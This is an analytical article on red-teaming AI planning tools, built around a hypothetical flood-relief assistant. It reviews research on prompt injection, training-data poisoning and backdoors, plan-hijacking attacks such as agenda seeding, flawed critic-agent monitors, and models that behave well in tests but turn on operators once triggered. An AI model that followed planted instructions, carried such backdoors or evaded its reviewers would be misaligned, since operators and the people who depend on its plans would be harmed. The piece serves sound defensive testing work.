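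That figure looks too high. It matches the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks, but only 401 attacks made the model comply fully and another 20 in part. Dheekonda and colleagues classed the other 253 as refusals. If each attack produced no more than one finding, at least 152 findings came from refusals, and the platform also rated exactly 152 findings as low severity. The model complied fully or partially in 421 of the 674 attacks, or about 62%, which is still a poor result.

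Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked, so a blind spot in the model could affect both steps. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can overestimate severity or mistake partial compliance for full success. Their platform lets a person reclassify any finding and then recalculates the totals. They didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's, so their claim of "weeks to hours" rests mostly on the speed of one demonstration. The target was a bare model with no document store or route calculator, so the trial resembled a large prompt collection more than a test of a planning tool.

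Other comparisons with human testers do favour automation. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their automated search found 47 confirmed weaknesses in one model, while human experts found 12 with the same query limit. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an analysis, also co-written by Pearce and Landers, of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at a set of hacking challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The challenges already had defined goals, whereas a tester of the flood assistant has to work out the goals first.

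Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built PIMiner, a system that attacks agents, so its targets are more like the flood assistant. It specialises in prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and hides this text in material such as a web page or a tool's reply. Unlike simpler search programs, which start afresh on every task, PIMiner keeps a library of strategies with notes on where each has worked and failed. For a new task, one model picks up to three strategies, another uses them to write and revise attacks, and a third updates the library afterwards. The attacking model also sees a summary of its recent attempts on similar tasks. When Wang and colleagues removed the library or this summary, fewer attacks succeeded.

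A task counted as a success if any of ten attempts worked. By that measure, PIMiner succeeded on 76.2% of tasks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in one benchmark and 86.7% in another. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded on 4.8% and 3.3%, which is one task in each, because the test sets had only 21 and 30 tasks. The attacking model was Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer than any of the Claude models it attacked.

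The benchmark also gave PIMiner feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded, which a real attacker would lack. The haulage employee would have to infer success from whether the office hired more trucks. An office that wants to use such a system on its own tool has to build an equivalent signal, which is much of the work still left to people. In the benchmarks, success means that the agent carried out a planted instruction. A false bridge limit contains no instruction, and the assistant can follow all its rules and still send a truck over the bridge. Someone who understands the office's work has to define that as a failure before any program can search for it.

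### From small weaknesses to a report

By this stage the tester may have a list of weaknesses that look harmless individually. Suppose the partners' channel lets senders fill in the "source" field of a report themselves. The assistant gives more weight to reports marked as engineers' inspections, and the approval screen shows a travel time but no sources. The haulage employee could combine these weaknesses by marking the false report as an inspection. The assistant would then give it more weight, and the officer would see nothing on the screen to raise suspicion.

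The tester has to run that whole sequence, because each step may work only some of the time. If the assistant accepts the false label in half the runs and then chooses the bridge in half of those, the complete attack succeeds in about a quarter of runs. The tester should also note which single repair would stop the attack. Here, the easiest is probably to have the software fill in the source from the sender's login.

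A screenshot of the dangerous plan is weak evidence because it leaves out the earlier messages, the documents the software retrieved, and any failed attempts before the successful one. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends recording the model version, date, settings, tester's access, full exchange, expected result, actual result and any attempts to reproduce it. For the flood assistant, the record should also include every request to the route calculator and every reply. Without the version and date, the office might repeat the test after the supplier has updated the model and conclude that the tester was wrong.

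When a tool's output is text, it is hard to decide what counts as a successful attack. OWASP suggests pairing each attack with an automatic check, such as searching the output for any series of digits after asking for somebody's phone number. That search would also flag a date, and a search for "old bridge" in the flood drafts would flag a plan that warns against using it. Checks on what the software did, such as the route it chose or the message it sent, are usually more reliable than searches of the text. Where only a person can judge, the judges need a written rule before they see any results. In a NIST pilot that ended in January 2025, the 51 testers received definitions and examples of the forbidden information before they started.

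The report ranks the findings by consequence and likelihood. For agents, OWASP recommends considering how much the tool can do without a person, whether the effect lasts into later sessions or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The false bridge limit ranks high because a truck going into the river can't be undone, although one approval is required first. The likelihood depends on how easily the haulage employee could get a false report into the system unnoticed, which is very easy in the flood office.

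A good report also lists what the tester didn't try. OWASP treats an untested route for documents as a finding. If the tester never sent a scanned PDF through the charity's upload page, the head of the office needs to know that before deciding how far to trust partners' reports.

### Repair and retest

The office can't retrain a model that it rents. It could add a standing instruction to treat partners' figures as doubtful, but the decision would still rest with the model, which the tester has just misled. The repairs in the table limit what can reach the route calculator or the document store, so they work even when the model accepts the false report. However, they can also block accurate information. A calculator that accepts only engineers' figures will ignore a haulage driver's correct report that a bridge has just collapsed. The office might therefore let partners' reports close a route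 but never open one.

In the retest, the tester repeats the original attack as many times as before, then tries variations, because a repair that blocks the exact wording may fail against a paraphrase. The tester also repeats the honest cases to check that the assistant can still plan a route. A filter that rejected every partner's report would pass the security test but leave the office without news from the field.

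The results go out of date whenever the model, instructions, documents or connected programs change. OWASP recommends running the tests regularly, and at least before deployment. The office can add each confirmed attack to the automatic checks it runs after every update.

### SABER, a test in the field

Testers do most of this work at a desk, on a copy of the tool. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to do it outdoors with military equipment. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, researchers have usually tested attacks on AI in simulations or in much tidier surroundings than a battlefield, so the risks to deployed systems remain largely unknown. The programme is meant to build a model red team for the Department of Defense and a process that others can reuse.

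In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, set out the plan for prospective contractors. Contractors develop attacks and combine them into a toolkit. A government team uses the toolkit, develops tactics and measures the effects. The contractors and the government team together form the red team. Separate blue teams supply vehicles that already work. The red team may alter objects in the surroundings, feed the AI misleading data, break into computers or interfere with radio signals, as long as this makes the AI fail.

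The first exercise uses a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The second uses a drone, and the red team tries to make it fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that each experiment takes at least seven days and that the red team will work with four levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. Comparing results across these levels would show how much an attacker gains from inside information, which testers rarely have time to measure in a single penetration test.

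Bastian's measure of the red team's effectiveness is R = 1 / (θ<sub>P</sub>P + θ<sub>T</sub>T + θ<sub>C</sub>C). P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to one. For example, if an attack cuts a vehicle's speed from 20 to 8 km/h, P is 0.4. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is about 2.1. A later attack that cut the speed to 4 km/h with the same T and C would raise R to 2.5, an increase of about 17%, which is less than the 20% improvement that Bastian set for the third experiment.

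The formula is less clear for the drone. Bastian lists mission failure rate as the measure under attack, which would make R fall as the attacks improved. The formula makes sense only if P uses the success rate under attack. A similar measure for the flood assistant could divide the tonnes delivered under attack by the tonnes delivered normally. The head of the office would learn more from this than from a count of successful prompts.

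SABER won't test tools like the flood assistant or Thunderforge. DARPA said language models are out of scope because the programme concentrates on AI that classifies what sensors detect. Defending against attacks is also out of scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the blue teams. The owner of a planning tool could copy SABER's repeated field experiments and varied levels of access, but would need different attacks.

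The plan covers 24 months, and DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025. On that timetable, two consecutive nine-month exercises could not both finish before May 2027. In January 2026, DARPA's programme page listed the programme's aims but no results.

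## The attack surface of a planning tool, part by part

A planning tool has different entry points from the vehicles in SABER: the ordinary software and accounts around the model, the user's input box, the documents and feeds the tool reads, its stored memory, the programs it calls, the model, the suppliers, and the screen on which a person reads the plan. Each requires an attacker to control something different. The usual penetration test contract covers the servers, accounts and web pages that the client owns, so it covers some of these parts fully and others hardly at all.

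### Accounts, servers and the input box

Like other office software, the flood assistant runs on servers, keeps files in a database and checks passwords. An attacker needs a stolen password or a server with a known flaw. Suppose someone gets into the account that maintains the route calculator and changes the stored weight of a loaded truck from 14 tonnes to 9. The old bridge, which the engineer limited to 10 tonnes, now passes every check. The language model has worked correctly, so a tester who studied only its replies would not find the cause. A normal contract covers the tests that look for such weaknesses, which include trying weak passwords, searching for outdated programs and checking whether one account can open another's files.

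An attacker needs a login to use the input box. The tester types requests meant to reveal the standing instructions, fetch restricted documents or make the model ignore its rules. Such requests are the main danger for a public chatbot, but a planning tool has far fewer users and the office knows who they are. The duty officer also has little to gain from misleading the assistant, since the officer can already choose any plan. A dishonest clerk could still keep the model busy with a stream of very long requests, making the officer wait half an hour for a plan during a flood.

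The box can also contain an outsider's words. If the officer pastes in an email from the charity, the charity's text enters the tool under the officer's name. A tester with no experience of AI will probably send malformed commands to the box and check that the database ignores them, without looking closely at the model's replies. The contract should ask the tester to check both the database and the replies.

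### Documents, live feeds and memory

The flood assistant reads much more text from documents than from the officer. To attack it through those documents, someone needs only the ability to write to one source that it reads. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's classification of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this ability resource control. The attacker can hide an instruction in a document, which is a form of prompt injection, or state something false.

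A live feed may carry only numbers, which leaves no room for an instruction, but a wrong number can be enough to produce a bad plan. Suppose the assistant takes the river level from a gauge that another agency runs. With the old bridge closed to loaded trucks, boats are the only way to get food to the town on the first day. An attacker makes the gauge read a metre too high, the assistant rules out the boat landing, and the town waits until the next morning for a convoy. The tester would give the test copy false readings, old readings and none at all, and check whether the plan includes a warning. A normal contract would not let the tester touch the real gauge, because the office can't authorise an attack on another agency's equipment.

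Military experts also expect attacks on incoming data. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), an Atlantic Council report, draws on interviews and a closed workshop to list the four most likely attacks on military AI. These are blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, spreading misinformation that fits no pattern the software has learned, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories.

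False data is harder to spot when a tool combines sources that deserve different amounts of trust. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that armed forces are under pressure to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public information because decision-support tools generally work better with more data. The article reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to both signals intelligence and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Such a mistake can happen without an enemy, but an enemy who knows that a tool uses public data can try to cause one.

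Mixing can remove the label showing where a claim came from. The engineer's inspection, the haulage firm's figure and a stranger's social media post may all appear as "route open" in the finished plan. If a local news site repeats the haulage firm's false bridge limit and the assistant retrieves both, the model may treat the repetition as independent confirmation. Mixing can also expose private information, for example when a delivery plan based partly on medical records shows every driver which houses need insulin.

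Planted public material reaches AI tools. The trade publication ExecutiveGov describes the Pravda network, pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Researchers at the Atlantic Council later found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. To test a planning tool for this weakness, the tester plants one false claim in the least trusted source and follows it to the finished plan, noting where its label disappears. A normal contract allows this only if it lists the sources and lets the tester write to copies of them.

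Some assistants also store notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or the results of earlier plans. An attacker has to get one false statement into a session that the software later condenses into a note. If the note records that the old bridge carried 14-tonne trucks last spring, it could affect plans for the next flood, even after someone has deleted the original report. To check for this, the tester plants a statement, closes the session, logs in later as a different officer and asks for a plan. A normal contract permits this test, but a short test on a copy with an empty memory will probably miss the problem.

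### Connected programs

An attacker must influence the model's requests to the connected programs or reach those programs directly. Suppose the office lets the assistant edit the transport schedule, although the assistant only needs to read it. A planted report could then lead the assistant to cancel two of the day's three loads, cutting the delivery from 18 tonnes to 6 before the officer sees a draft.

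The tester lists each program's permissions, then sends that program requests that the assistant should never make. A normal contract covers programs that the office runs. However, a tester who doesn't know that the assistant has its own account can't check what that account is allowed to do.

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, studied attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. Its researchers mapped the attacks step by step to find "chokepoints", the techniques attackers rely on and where defences are best concentrated. In a planning tool, the officer's approval is an obvious place for a chokepoint. If connected programs can't change anything without that approval, a planted report also has to get past the officer before it can change anything through them.

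### The model and its training data

To attack the model itself, someone must change its weights or plant material in its training data. Developers collect much of this data from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker might buy some of the web domains on a published list of training sources and replace their pages. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

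Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of planted documents mattered more than their share. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models received much more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data.

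Most planted documents began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was harmless. The model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

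A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked in models of every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

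Smaller experiments had similar results. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Another, planted during fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to this second backdoor.

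Producing gibberish is simple to learn and easy to measure. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model recommend the old bridge whenever a report names a certain haulage firm and plan normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also didn't put the models with planted pretraining data through the realistic later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they don't claim a complete attack on a finished product. They placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size" goes beyond the evidence, which stops at 13 billion parameters.

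A hostile state might plant a backdoor in a model during training if it expected many governments to rent that model. It could then get the trigger into the tool through an ordinary field report. The flood office's tester can try suspicious phrases but not every possible trigger. Because the weights belong to the supplier, a normal testing contract doesn't cover the model's training.

### Suppliers and partners

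The flood office depends on a model vendor, a hosting company, a map provider and the writers of many free software components. Vassilev and colleagues observe that AI inherits many weaknesses from the traditional software supply chain and adds new dependencies, such as models and data from other companies. An attacker who controls one supplier can affect all its customers. For example, if a tampered map update removed the weight limits for one district, and the route calculator treated a missing limit as no limit, heavy trucks there would take the shortest road even if its bridges could not carry them.

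The tester can give the calculator a damaged map file and see whether it stops or carries on. A normal contract doesn't cover attacks on the map provider's systems, because only the provider can authorise them. The office can ask its suppliers for their test results, though it may receive only a summary. The Pentagon has the same problem on a larger scale, since its GenAI.mil platform offers commercial language models.

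Allies that build a model together depend on one another as they would on outside suppliers. In *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) consider a scheme in which each country trains a shared model on its own secret data and sends the others only the changes to the weights. Although the documents stay at home, a dishonest member could extract secrets from them by questioning the shared model. It could also benefit from the model without contributing, or use its updates to introduce reasoning errors or spread false information. Lee and colleagues ran no experiments, so a tester should treat these attacks as possibilities to check.

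### The screen

An attacker who can influence which information the officer sees, and in what order, may not need to change anything else. In the flood office, the engineer's 10-tonne limit might appear only after two clicks, beneath the words "route open". The officer could then send trucks that exceed the limit, even though the assistant retrieved the right document.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output and check it less. They think the risk is greatest when software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation under time pressure. The military tool in their worked example shows a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm beside each target. These details would help a careful reader, but a planted report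 could distort the confidence level along with the recommendation.

Kunertova's experts judged people the most vulnerable component of military AI, ahead of data and algorithms, with computing power last. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, and few test contracts would check it. A normal contract covers the page's code, for example whether a planted report can make the officer's browser run a hostile program, but rarely what the officer understood. To find that out, the tester could give several officers a draft with a dangerous route, show the sources to half of them, and count how many in each group notice the danger.

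### How the catalogues divide these attacks

NIST, MITRE and OWASP each publish a catalogue that covers most of these attacks, but the three are organised differently. In the NIST catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, expose private information or enable misuse. They also sort attacks by what the attacker controls: training data, queries, outside resources such as documents, or the model itself.

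MITRE's ATLAS catalogue follows the stages of an attack, like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. Its "tactics" are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and its "techniques" are ways of achieving them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version. That version added techniques for attacking agents, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the November version had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. According to Zenity, the first update of 2026 reflects the way agents increasingly act across tools, identities, memory and services. Because the catalogue is growing this quickly, it is a poor basis for a claim of complete coverage.

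ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, with "feasible" meaning that it has worked in a research setting. These grades can help a tester choose what to try first in a two-week test. In May, MITRE (2026) described code for re-enacting attacks, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and planned to release it publicly.

OWASP's lists are the shortest. Its 2025 list for language-model applications has ten risks, and a separate list for agents has another ten. The table matches the parts of a planning tool with the closest entries in the NIST and OWASP catalogues. It omits ATLAS, whose stages don't correspond to individual parts.

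| Part of the tool | What the attacker controls, in NIST's terms | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|
| Software and accounts | No AI category; ordinary software security | Identity and privilege abuse |
| Input box | Queries | Prompt injection; system prompt leakage |
| Documents and feeds | Resources | Prompt injection; vector and embedding weaknesses |
| Stored memory | Resources, if the attacker writes to it through a document | Memory and context poisoning |
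| Connected programs | No separate kind of control; "compromising connected resources" appears among the privacy attacks | Excessive agency; tool misuse |
| Model and training data | Training data or the model | Data and model poisoning |
| Suppliers | A separate group of supply chain attacks | Supply chain |
| Screen | No category | Human-agent trust exploitation |

The haulage firm's false bridge limit is hard to classify. In NIST's terms, the attacker controls a resource and wants to corrupt the output. But Vassilev and colleagues link control of resources to indirect prompt injection, in which the document carries an instruction, and the firm's report contains only a number. OWASP's entry on misinformation mainly concerns false statements the model produces by itself. ATLAS comes closest, because it lists a technique for planting misleading content in material that a tool retrieves. None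 of the three has an obvious place for the false gauge reading, which causes harm by removing a good option from the officer's list.

The gauge could also fail without an attack. Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that no attacker caused, so their classification covers a tampered gauge but not a faulty one, even if both lead to the same plan. Kunertova warns that as military AI becomes more complex, people will find it hard to tell foreign interference from system failure.

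Authors also use the labels inconsistently. Lee and colleagues call all four of their threats prompt injection, although one involves changing training data and weights, which NIST would call poisoning. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS because teams without a shared vocabulary overlook risks or treat them as a formality. That is a good reason to use a catalogue, but a buyer should still describe each attack in the contract by its entry point and consequence. For example, "test whether a partner's report can send a truck over the old bridge" covers the bridge limit however the attack is classified, whereas "test for prompt injection" leaves it out.

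### Are these weaknesses new?

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that differ in kind from existing cyber risks. She thinks the consequences differ, because interference with a tool that commanders depend on can affect whether they see, decide and act in time. In the future she considers most plausible, good security habits and a reliable power supply keep the risks manageable. She is less categorical in a second, more dangerous scenario, where rapid adoption "creates new vulnerabilities" as people lose control over decisions.

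Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that tools built on the most advanced models could fail in ways "qualitatively distinct" from ordinary software defects. Their examples include poisoned training data, misleading live inputs, and models that behave well in tests but act against their operators when a trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues also say that machine learning allows attacks that traditional software does not. Yet they compare a language model's failure to separate instructions from data with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Misleading inputs are an even older problem, since armies built dummy tanks long before they used computers.

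RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND Europe for the British Foreign Office, concentrates on how attacks on military and infrastructure AI could affect credibility, trust and escalation between states, and their ability to identify the attacker. It finds that earlier research paid little attention to these effects. The study is compatible with Kunertova's view, which also emphasizes consequences.

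An older RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), examined ways to hide objects from the Pentagon's AI and found many of them infeasible in practice because they required too much knowledge and unrealistic access. That conclusion doesn't carry over well to planning tools that read reports, because an attacker like the haulage employee needs only a way to send reports and a believable sentence.

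The disagreement depends largely on how broadly one defines a "kind" of vulnerability. The flood office has more reason to care whether existing methods can find and repair each weakness. They can for stolen passwords, excessive permissions and damaged map files, and Vectra AI estimates that about 70% of the defences in ATLAS correspond to existing security controls. They work less well for a backdoor in a model. Programmers have hidden backdoors in ordinary software for decades, but an inspector can read that software line by line, and nobody can yet read the weights of a large model that way. A plausible false report has no complete repair either, because the assistant is useful only if it accepts its partners' reports some of the time. An office that took "nothing new in kind" as a reason to buy an ordinary penetration test would probably leave both model backdoors and false reports untested.

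## Prompt injection and attacks on the planning step

The software can use labels to separate the instructions, the question and the reports in the flood assistant's context window, but the labels are also text. Nothing in the model's design forces it to follow the text labeled as instructions and treat the text labeled as reports only as information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Attacks on the planning step can change a plan even without giving the model an instruction.

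### Why a model can follow the wrong text

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. Programmers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. A language model receives both as one stream of text, so an instruction in a field report can influence its answer just as an instruction from the developers can. Developers train models to give the developers' instructions more weight, which makes a model less likely to follow planted ones but doesn't rule it out.

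Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call this a lack of privilege isolation, which lets planted text imitate trusted text. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, such as a clerk who types a request meant to override the standing instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the instruction in something the model will read later. The haulage employee could add a sentence to a field report telling the assistant to recommend the firm's trucks, and the duty officer would trigger the attack by asking for a plan. The survey covers 37 papers on attacks, 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect. It counts poisoned document stores and training data as a third route.

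Injected text can mislead an agent without giving it an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on two Anthropic products. In one demonstration, a user asked Claude in Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, to summarise the customer reviews on a page. One review contained text that resembled the browser's description of a button. The agent took this text for a link to the rest of the review, but clicked the button that buys the product. False data about the source of a piece of text also misled Claude Code, a programming agent. The demonstrations included a confirmation dialog, so an attentive user had a chance to stop the action.

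Most individual injection attempts fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, gives a success rate of 3.4% for each of three common strategies, all tried at least 50,000 times: ordering the model to break its rules, hiding the order in ordinary-looking content, and posing as someone with authority. At that success rate, a haulage employee who made twenty independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

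### Why the plan is worth attacking

The flood assistant makes its most important choices early, when it defines the problem and then selects which options to compare. It works out loads, timings and driver instructions afterwards. Suppose a partner's report leads it to treat the problem as a shortage of trucks, when the real difficulty is the lack of a safe road. The assistant compares haulage firms, divides the 18 tonnes among them and drafts a timetable. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the assistant never considers boats. A filter that searches for forbidden words or orders to the model would find nothing, because the report could pass for an honest opinion.

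*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) writes a plan as π = P(g, x), where P is the planner, g is the goal and x is everything else the planner reads. The attacker can't change g, so they add text to x to get a different plan for the same goal. Wang measures the reach of an attack as the share of steps that change. In a ten-step plan, planted text that alters one tool call changes a tenth of the steps, while text that alters the plan can change all ten. This contrast is slightly overstated, because an agent that revises its plan after each tool reply can carry one false reply into every later step. Still, it explains why an attacker with a single opportunity would target the initial plan.

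### Plans that pass their own review

Developers often add a second agent to review the first one's work. Wang tested a version with three agents: a planner that divides the goal into steps, an executor that carries them out, and a critic that labels the result as aligned with the goal, drifted or unsafe. All three used the same language model, a common way to save money. The attacker could not see the system's inner workings and could only add a passage to the planner's input, disguised as a tool's reply or a retrieved document. The passage replaced the goal, reordered the priorities, planted false facts or gave the planner a new role. Wang ran 3,479 trials with nine models on four tasks (a financial report, medical information, help with code and a travel plan).

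GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate, 68%, but this doesn't support Wang's conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable. Wang counts an attack as successful when the model's own critic labels the result drifted or unsafe, so a model whose critic flagged nothing would score zero, whether the attacks had failed or worked perfectly. GPT-5's critic flagged 90% of the plans when the attacker replaced the goal, but only 40% when the attacker planted false facts, which is the closest of the four attacks to the false bridge limit.

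The results for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B are more worrying because their critics flagged at most 5% of the plans under any attack, although many steps had changed. To check whether the changes made the plans worse, Wang had two models score how well each plan matched the goal. Plans from clean runs scored 1.0, while attacked plans that the critic had passed averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama.

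Wang attributes the critics' failure to the shared model, which supposedly has the same blind spot as planner and critic. But Llama-3.3-70B was also one of the two judges, and its scores closely matched those of the other judge, DeepSeek-V3.1. As a judge, Llama therefore seems to have detected the drift in its own plans that it had missed as a critic. The critic's instructions or its three coarse labels may explain the failure equally well.

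Wang proposes having a different model write a reference plan and flagging any plan that differs greatly from it. This method flagged 71% to 89% of GPT-4o's attacked plans, depending on the attack, and all of Llama's. It also flagged every DeepSeek-R1 plan under two of the attacks, although by Wang's measure those attacks had not changed any steps. The detector may therefore be picking up ordinary differences in how two models plan. Wang tested it only on attacked trials, so its false alarm rate in normal use is unknown.

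### Evidence that comes too late

Many agents revise their plans as they work, which should help them recover from a bad start. In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each revision helps. They tested GPT-5.1 in four agent designs on 112 tasks from 16 domains, which involved judgements such as whether a financial product is worth buying. The simplest design revised its plan using only the replies from its tools, while the others added self-criticism, a written reflection on past steps or a check against outside sources. The attacker controlled one document that the agent had to review. The tools were accurate and held evidence against the attacker's preferred answer.

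The first round of feedback corrected 46% of the biased plans. The second corrected 13% of those that remained, and the third corrected 7% of the rest. Out of 100 biased plans, about 54 would still be biased after the first round, 47 after the second and 44 after the third, close to the final attack success rate of 43.5%.

The plans that reach the third round might be the hardest to correct. To test this, Zang and colleagues forced the bias to survive one chosen round and left the other rounds unchanged. This raised the final attack success rate by 29.9 percentage points when they chose the first round, 9.0 for the second and 3.8 for the third. However, the correction rates alone would predict that order, since disabling a round that corrects 46% of plans has a larger effect than disabling one that corrects 7%.

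In a second, more convincing test, Zang and colleagues introduced the same planted content at different times, always with the same number of feedback rounds remaining. The attack succeeded in 43.5% of tasks when the agent read the content before planning, and in 38.7%, 34.4% and 29.9% when it read the content after one, two and three rounds respectively. Planted content is therefore more effective when the agent reads it early, though it still works fairly often later.

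The attack works partly because the agent keeps rereading its own earlier reasoning. When Zang and colleagues let it see only the previous round, attack success fell from 43.5% to 30.7%. They also wrote opening plans with different slants. Attacks succeeded in 45.1% of tasks when the plan slanted mildly towards the attacker's answer, and in 37.4% when it slanted strongly. A plan that openly ignores the task's criteria is apparently easier to correct than one that slightly favours the attacker's answer.

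The agents also missed evidence they could have found. With no contrary evidence available, the attack succeeded in 58.8% of tasks. The rate fell to 43.5% when the agent searched for evidence in its usual way, and to 18.3% when the researchers gave it everything relevant. In the flood office, the assistant could plan a route over the bridge without looking up the engineer's 10-tonne limit, even though the limit is in the document store.

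Zang and colleagues then built a system that writes documents designed to survive the first round. It learns general rules from 15 practice tasks and applies them to new documents. An attacker who could query the target up to 50 times and see summaries of its plans succeeded in 76.1% of tasks, averaged over six agent designs and five models. An attacker who had no access to the target and practised on a stand-in model succeeded in 72.0%. Without an attack, the agents chose the attacker's preferred answer in 9.0% of tasks. The small difference between the two attackers is a problem for the flood office, because a haulage employee with no access to its tool could practise on a commercial model at home.

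### Changing the question or the names

An attacker can also change how the agent compares the existing options without altering the facts about them. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web over several rounds and write a report with citations. Of the 34 earlier studies it reviewed, only nine dealt with planning. In the paper's own attack, called agenda seeding, a web page gives conventional buying advice but claims that most reviewers overlook an important measure, which the attacker has invented. Two other pages by the attacker explain the measure and report that a certain product scores highest on it. The agent often searches for the measure without being told to, because it is designed to follow new leads.

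Luo and colleagues tested this attack in an offline collection of web pages covering 20 kinds of consumer product, each with invented brands and a clear best choice. They compared it with two other attacks that also used three pages. One praised the attacker's product directly, and the other added an instruction addressed to AI assistants. They ran three models in 3,520 trials, including tests of defences. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent made the attacker's product its first choice.

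| Attack | 18 honest pages per product type | 6 honest pages per product type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Direct praise | 0% | 6% |
| Direct praise and an order to AI assistants | 5% | 1% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

Direct praise failed because the honest pages contradicted it, but none of those pages mentioned the invented measure, so they didn't contradict it. Results varied widely by model. With six honest pages, agenda seeding changed the first choice in 47.5% of runs with Qwen3.8-Flash but only 7.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's reports included the invented measure, but it rarely determined the ranking.

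A haulier could try the same approach on a relief office. It might publish an article arguing that planners neglect "driver familiarity" with flooded roads, followed by a table ranking its own drivers first. Emergency planning in one river valley attracts little online discussion, so the haulier's pages might have few competitors.

Changing the names in a planning problem can also make a language model plan worse. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, used formal problems that define each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true afterwards. A conventional planning program uses only those rules, so it finds the same solution whether an action is called "load truck" or "sleep". Language models also draw on the ordinary meanings of words. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small attacking model to choose new names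 for the actions, objects and conditions, and rewarded it when the target model's plan failed. The new names reduced planning performance by over 70%, even with relatively easy tasks and planning methods designed to be robust.

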